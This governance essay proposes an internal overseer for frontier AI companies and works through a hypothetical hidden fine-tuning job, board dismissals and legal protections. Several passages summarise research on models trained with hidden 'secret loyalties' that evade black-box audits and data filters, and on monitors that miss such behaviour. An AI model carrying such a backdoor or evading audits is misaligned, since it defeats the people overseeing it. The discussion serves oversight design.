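Suppose a company's computing records show 100,000 processor-hours on one cluster in May, but the company's register accounts for only 94,000. The overseer rules out crashed jobs and idle machines. All 6,000 missing hours belong to one account, which used 50 processors for five days, from 18 to 22 May. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune an existing one. The company deletes job logs after 90 days, so the last logs from those five days will disappear on 20 August.

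The statute does not provide for a register, so if the company copied its rules exactly, the overseer would have nothing to compare and the case would end here. The rest of this case assumes that the company keeps a register anyway.

On 1 June the overseer asks for the account's logs. Three days later the head of the project refuses because the project is restricted, which would not be enough on its own, and because a customer contract forbids disclosure. The overseer appeals to the chief executive, who has no deadline for answering. In late June the chief executive offers a one-page summary that describes the work as a customer demonstration, and promises to look into the rest.

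By 31 July the overseer has run out of alternatives and notifies the outside body. A bolder overseer could have done so in June, but the rule about exhausting "all possible alternatives" encourages overseers to wait.

On 3 August the board dismisses the overseer by email with immediate effect, and the IT department closes their accounts. The board makes a company lawyer the acting overseer, arguing that the successor clause doesn't mention dismissal. The overseer sues. The judge agrees that the board broke the notice rule but sees little point in reinstating someone the board could properly remove a month later. The logs disappear on 20 August. The outside body knows that 6,000 hours are missing but now has little chance of learning what they were for.

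Under the repaired rules, if the overseer makes the same request on 1 June, the company must immediately stop deleting the relevant logs and answer by 6 June.

On 6 June the head of the project signs a refusal that cites the customer contract. The outside body receives it on 13 June, 48 days earlier than under the copied rules. On 15 June, before the outside body has ruled, the board emails the overseer an immediate dismissal and the IT department closes the overseer's accounts. The dismissal has no effect, and the halt begins. The halt prevents the company from releasing a new model on 22 June as planned.

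On 17 June the directors restore the overseer's access and send the outside body a proper notice with detailed reasons. The overseer can now work until 17 July. On 20 June the outside body rejects the refusal to share the logs, because a customer contract can limit how the overseer reads them but doesn't allow the company to withhold them. By 23 June the overseer is reading the logs in a secure room. If the board still wants to remove the overseer in July, the deputy will receive the complete file.

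The logs might show that an engineer really did prepare a customer demonstration and forgot to register it. Someone would then add the entry, and the release might be only a couple of days late. Or the logs might lead the overseer to a copy of the company's best model that was fine-tuned on an executive's orders and that only the executive can use. The overseer would then have to find out how the fine-tuning had changed the model.

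### The people and tools the office needs

An investigator can tell from emails and approvals who ordered a model's fine-tuning, but finding out whether the model now has a secret loyalty requires testing it, which is a different skill.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, show how hard the second question can be. They trained three small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise, then tried to detect this by questioning the models. When they did not know which politician a model favoured, none of their five standard methods worked, and an automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Even when they knew the politician's name, no standard method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

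Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 samples and rate how suspicious each was. In one mixture, five of the seven samples that got the highest rating were planted. In the most diluted mixture, one of three was. These numbers are small, but one planted example is enough to start an investigation.

Even that might fail against a skilled attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe planted data that got past an AI filter even though the filter had been given exact details of the attack. They want auditors to examine the model's internals as well, though attackers can design against that too. An honest overseer would report that certain tests had found no secret loyalty, without claiming that the model had none.

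*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* separates audits of governance, systems and models, which is a useful guide to hiring.

| Work | People | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who decided what | Auditors, investigators and a lawyer | Minutes, messages, approvals and interviews |
| Checking logs, permissions and computing records | Security and data-centre engineers | Job records, invoices and logs that executives cannot alter |
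| Testing models and their training data | Machine-learning researchers | Weights, training data, code and processors of their own |

Model testers would be the hardest to find. The paper notes that their skills are scarce and that their results go out of date fastest, as new ways of attacking models appear. Established methods for auditing governance and ordinary IT security need less adaptation. A nominee for IC IG needs no technical background, and a company overseer could likewise come from accounting, law or investigations, but would then need a deputy who can evaluate model tests.

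The office could also contract outside specialists for particular jobs, as the U.S. Code lets the IC IG do. Permanent staff would still have to set the questions and check the answers. They should not receive company shares, because a finding that delayed a release could cost them money.

No human team could read all of a large company's logs, so the office would need AI systems to search them. Using the company's own model would be risky, since that model might have the loyalty the office is trying to detect. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and have the systems check one another's work. An overseer could similarly use another developer's model, run on a machine that cannot send the logs outside the company.

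Computing time is therefore as important as salaries. A company could keep the overseer's office fully staffed and still prevent it from testing anything by giving its computing jobs the lowest priority. The IC IG's budget request has a separate line for training, with a certification that the amount is enough. A company overseer's request should have one for processors, and the outside body should see what the overseer asked for and what the company gave. Disclosing a cut would not reverse it, so another remedy would be to set the overseer's money and computing time for several years at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for outside evaluators' funding.

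The office's own work needs testing too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples in training data to check that the company's filters still catch them. The outside body could test the register in a similar way by having a trusted engineer run an unregistered job of a few hundred processor-hours. If the overseer's staff missed it, their next certificate would deserve much less trust.

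## Could such an overseer restrain the people who control the company?

An overseer could restrain the people who control a frontier AI company only if its warnings reached someone with power over those people, and if they couldn't rewrite the rules that protect the overseer. No frontier company clearly meets both conditions. A law could probably protect a company overseer better than Congress protects an IG, but it would be harder to find a recipient who would act on the warnings.

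### Who would act on a warning?

An IG's warning goes to Congress, whose members answer to their own voters and control the agency's budget. A company has no equivalent of Congress. Its directors, executives and large shareholders often have the same financial interest in releasing the next model, so an overseer's report could reach only people who would prefer to ignore it.

Congress has not been a very reliable ally to inspectors general. The intelligence committees learned of Atkinson's removal the day it happened and could not stop it. But Congress does control things the agencies need, such as money and legal powers. Whoever receives an overseer's reports would need similar control over things the company needs.

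| Recipient | What it could do with a warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Question executives, stop a release, replace the chief executive | Whoever elects them can usually replace them |
| A trust that appoints directors | Replace directors who ignore the warning | Does not run the company |
| A state attorney general | Investigate, sue and seek penalties | Usually needs a breach of state law |
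| A federal regulator | Refuse permission to release a model, if Congress gives it that power | The President can control it |
| Congress | Subpoena executives, hold hearings, change the law | Slow, and often short of technical staff |

Unlike the White House, a company can't claim executive privilege to keep information from Congress. Gabbard's office cited that privilege when it withheld an intelligence report from the Gang of Eight. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how governments use AI. Checking a company's models would take much the same expertise.

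State attorneys general can have more influence than their small role in AI law suggests. They supervise charities, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI, so in October 2025 the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained several conditions, including advance notice of major governance changes and a safety committee that could halt a model's release.

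No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general would have to rely on ordinary laws such as California's SB 53. That law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A federal regulator with power over releases would be the hardest recipient to ignore, but after *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the head of such a regulator at will. GAO answers to Congress instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* suggests that GAO could house a new office to test the models government uses. GAO could investigate and publish, but it could not block a release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

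In the federal government, the President controls the regulator that has the power to stop a company, while GAO is outside his control but can only report. The overseer should send both the same report on the same day, so that GAO could tell Congress if the regulator did nothing. The independent directors should also get the report, because they could act on it that day.

### When the owners can replace the board

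A board can protect an overseer only as long as its directors keep their own seats. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that within three days, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again, with a new board.

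The directors lost because the company was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had promised the staff jobs. No shareholder had outvoted the board. Fortune (2026) describes the outcome as a defeat for the board's safety-minded members, who lost their seats while Altman stayed.

An overseer would ask for much less than those directors did. Employees who would resign to save a popular chief executive might not resign to stop someone from reading computing records. But they would probably side with the chief executive if they thought a report would delay a release and cut the value of their shares.

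Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Some director would then always have a duty to read the overseer's warnings. The requirement would help less in a company whose founder chooses the directors.

#### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports became a listed company on 19 November 2026, has tried to divide control. It has five classes of common stock, and only one was for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports. Two of the others matter most for an overseer:

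- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- **Class F** is a single share owned by a company that belongs to seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

These terms come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out. Selling more shares to the public would not dilute that vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

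*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first and three eventually. The trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan to the board.

Suppose Anthropic had an overseer and four founders wanted to dismiss that person. If dismissal needed the board's approval, the trust's directors could refuse, and the founders could not replace those directors with their own votes alone. The overseer would be better protected than one at a company where the founder elects the whole board.

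However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board in 2023 with similar support from the staff. Popular AI notes that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so a trustee who received a warning could advise the company or change its directors, but could not order anyone to hand over a file.

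The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot know how secure the trust is. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) examined the company's charter as it stood before the share sale and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the unpublished agreement let a large majority of them dissolve it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic concedes that this status does not make directors directly accountable to those people. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance.

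#### What a charter, a contract and a statute can fix

In Delaware, changing a company's charter, its founding legal document, normally requires a board decision and a shareholder vote, and can also require the consent of a particular class of shares. Anthropic's charter could therefore require the trust's agreement to dismiss the overseer or change this rule. A founder could not remove the rule alone. But the trust might agree to drop it during a big negotiation, such as a merger or a share sale, when a company rewrites much of its charter anyway.

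An employment contract is weaker, because a court will usually award money for a broken contract rather than force an employer to take someone back. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so having to pay several years of an overseer's salary would not deter it from dismissing one. A contract with a major customer might work better. If a government department or a large bank made the overseer's access a condition of buying, dismissing the overseer would cost the company revenue.

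Only a statute provides protection that the controlling shareholders cannot remove themselves. It can void the overseer's dismissal and require the company to reinstate them. Companies can lobby to weaken the statute, but they would have to do so in public.

### Stronger protection than an IG has

*Slaughter* protects the President's control over officials who use executive power. An overseer employed by a company uses no such power, so the company's directors have no similar constitutional claim to dismiss the overseer at will.

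Some laws and regulations already limit private firms' power to dismiss the people who check them from the inside. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, only a mutual fund's board can remove the fund's chief compliance officer, and a majority of its independent directors must approve. The European Union's data protection law forbids companies to dismiss data protection officers for doing their job.

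A statute could go further and allow a company to dismiss its overseer only for misconduct or inability to do the work. That would also give a court a better reason to reinstate a dismissed overseer than Judge Reyes had to reinstate the IGs. The IGs stood to lose a month in the job, but an overseer dismissed without cause with four years left would lose all four.

A federal statute could still raise constitutional problems if it made the overseer too much like a government officer. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review treat the FTC's powers, which include investigating private parties to enforce federal law, as a practical guide to what counts as executive power. An overseer whom the company hires, and who only investigates and reports, does not exercise such powers on the government's behalf.

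If a federal agency chose the overseer, directed the inquiries and let the overseer block a release, a company could argue that the overseer was enforcing federal law against it, and that the President must be able to dismiss anyone who does that. If the company won, the President could dismiss an overseer whom the law was meant to protect from the company's chief executive.

Courts could strike down the overseer's protection from dismissal even if the job were called private. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, as a private non-profit corporation. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court still treated the board's members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. Giving the overseer a low rank might not help either because, as Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes, *Slaughter* left unsettled whether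 junior officers can be protected from dismissal.

The decision also offers some support for the other side. The Supreme Court pointed out that Congress has chartered bodies, including the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, without giving them executive power. It also cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress legislate.

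The safest design would keep the overseer within the company. The company would appoint the overseer, and the statute would set the qualifications and limit dismissal. An outside body could reject a nominee who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, which is easier to defend than letting that body choose the overseer. If the company had to halt a release because it had excluded the overseer, a regulator or court would enforce the halt.

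A state law would avoid the removal problem because *Slaughter* concerns the President, but Congress could override that law. If a law forced a company to open its files to someone who reports to officials, the company might also object under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Letting the company contest a request before it faces any penalty would weaken that objection.

### One person who sees everything

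An overseer with access to every project would attract foreign spies, and could also misuse that access for personal ends. In a listed company, the overseer might learn of a failed safety test before investors did and trade on it. An overseer who reads executives' messages could also keep embarrassing ones to use as leverage.

An overseer's office might add a dozen people to the hundreds who already work on a company's models, but that number is a poor guide to the risk, because the overseer could betray every project, while an engineer who sells secrets can usually betray only one.

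The company could split access so that one investigator reads approvals and messages, a tester examines the weights, and neither can open the other's material alone. If the company took this too far, it would repeat the problem of the four teams on the tapped cable, none of which knew enough to notice the crime. The overseer should therefore see the whole register and every finding, but need a second person present to open the most dangerous files.

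A log of everything the office opens would discourage misuse and help trace a leak. But if the company's security staff could read it immediately, executives would find out whom the overseer was investigating. The log should therefore go first to the outside body, and to the company after the inquiry closes. If the outside body saw signs of a leak, it could involve the company's security staff sooner.

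A small team is easier to vet but leaves more records unread. A few well-vetted people with good search tools are probably the better choice, since a company that saw the office as a security risk would have a plausible excuse to deny it access.

The outside body needs protection as well, especially if it receives reports from several companies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing a testing body's results into public ratings, findings confidential to the lab and classified details of what a model can do. They want to define these categories from the first day, because national security labels spread when left undefined. An overseer's reports could follow the same division. To act on most warnings, a regulator needs to know who broke which rule, but not how to use the dangerous capability.

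### Deadlines in a fast-moving company

Congress wrote the IC IG's deadlines for agencies whose programmes can last for years. Stellar Wind, for example, ran for more than five years. An AI company, by contrast, can alter a model, copy it and start using it within days.

The IC IG has 14 days to assess a complaint and the DNI has seven to forward it, so three weeks can pass even if both meet their deadlines. The repaired rules for a company would be no faster when a file is disputed, since opening it could take 22 days. In that time, someone could run the five-day fine-tuning job from the hypothetical case four times.

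People need time to read evidence and hear the other side, so shortening every deadline would not solve this. The company's systems could instead automatically keep all relevant logs from the moment of a request and block any model that is not on the register. An inquiry could then take three weeks without evidence disappearing or an unregistered model staying in use.

Forethought recommends automatically reporting suspicious AI behaviour inside government to oversight bodies. It argues that AI's speed makes human oversight harder. But it also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can check. A company overseer could use similar alerts.

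Alerts can help the overseer decide where to look first, but they can't replace the inquiry. If a company's AI systems took a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the office would get 100 false alarms a day. A model with a secret loyalty might also leave nothing suspicious in its written reasoning.

The 30 days' notice before a dismissal is different, because the overseer keeps working during that time. The faster the company moves, the more an overseer can catch in a month. Shortening the notice to match the pace of AI would mostly help a company that wanted to remove its overseer.

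### A partisan or captured overseer

Republicans still accuse Atkinson of political bias over the 2019 complaint, and a company overseer would face similar suspicions. An overseer who disliked military contracts, for example, might keep finding problems in military projects. This could do real harm to the company's reputation, but the overseer could not cancel a contract. The directors and the outside body would see the evidence and the company's reply, and could check whether the office had treated other projects the same way.

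The bigger danger is probably an overseer who becomes too friendly with the company. The company provides the overseer's salary and office, and employs most of the people the overseer talks to. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the firms that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Even a board with a majority of public members may not be enough. They note that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority has such a board, but that critics still worry its public members' conflicts of interest will draw it away from public priorities.

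The outside body could collect money from the companies and use it to fund the overseer. An overseer limited to one term of perhaps six years would not need to please the board in the last year to be reappointed. The overseer should also have to wait before taking a job at any frontier AI company. A long wait would make it harder to hire model testers, who are already scarce, so the wait might have to be shorter for them.

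Outsiders would struggle to spot a captured overseer, because an honest one at a well-run company would also report few problems. Secret tests, such as the unregistered job that an outside body might arrange, would catch an overseer who had stopped looking, but not one who recognised the job as a test and reported it while staying silent about real problems.

### When the government wants control

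Most of these arrangements assume that the danger comes from the company and rely on the government to prevent it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch could want a model with a hidden loyalty to its leaders, and that the agencies now able to look for such a model are part of that branch.

Officials can pressure AI companies in many ways. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for advanced chips, and two other agencies enforce competition law. The foundation thinks a company in this position may give officials what they want before they ask.

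After *Slaughter*, a President can coordinate that pressure more easily. *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, discusses Justice Gorsuch's concurrence and warns that health-care companies at odds with an administration could face action from several agencies at once. AI companies have similar reasons to worry. According to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated through a supply-chain designation.

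A badly designed overseer could make this worse. An official who received every report would know the company's weaknesses and which threat would hurt it most. If the reports went only to one agency, and the overseer discovered that people in that agency had asked for a secret loyalty, its warning would go to those same people, as the complaint about Gabbard went to her own office.

The statute should therefore let the overseer withhold a report from any recipient accused in it, much as SB 53 lets a company keep a report from an accused director. At least one recipient must also be outside the executive branch. GAO and the congressional committees would qualify, but the President's party may control Congress. The statute could add a state attorney general, whom no federal official can dismiss, though attorneys general also have party ties and political ambitions.

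An honest overseer could also help a company resist pressure from officials. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that if outsiders regularly check a lab's models, the lab can truthfully tell an official that it could not insert a backdoor undetected.

The overseer would see little of how a model was used once the government took delivery of it. According to Forethought, government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data on how an agency uses its AI. The overseer could check that the company delivered the model it had tested, but would not see an agency using that model to spy on protesters. Even a model with no hidden loyalty could help someone seize power if it obeyed that person's orders. The agency's own IG, whom the President can dismiss, would be responsible for catching such misuse.
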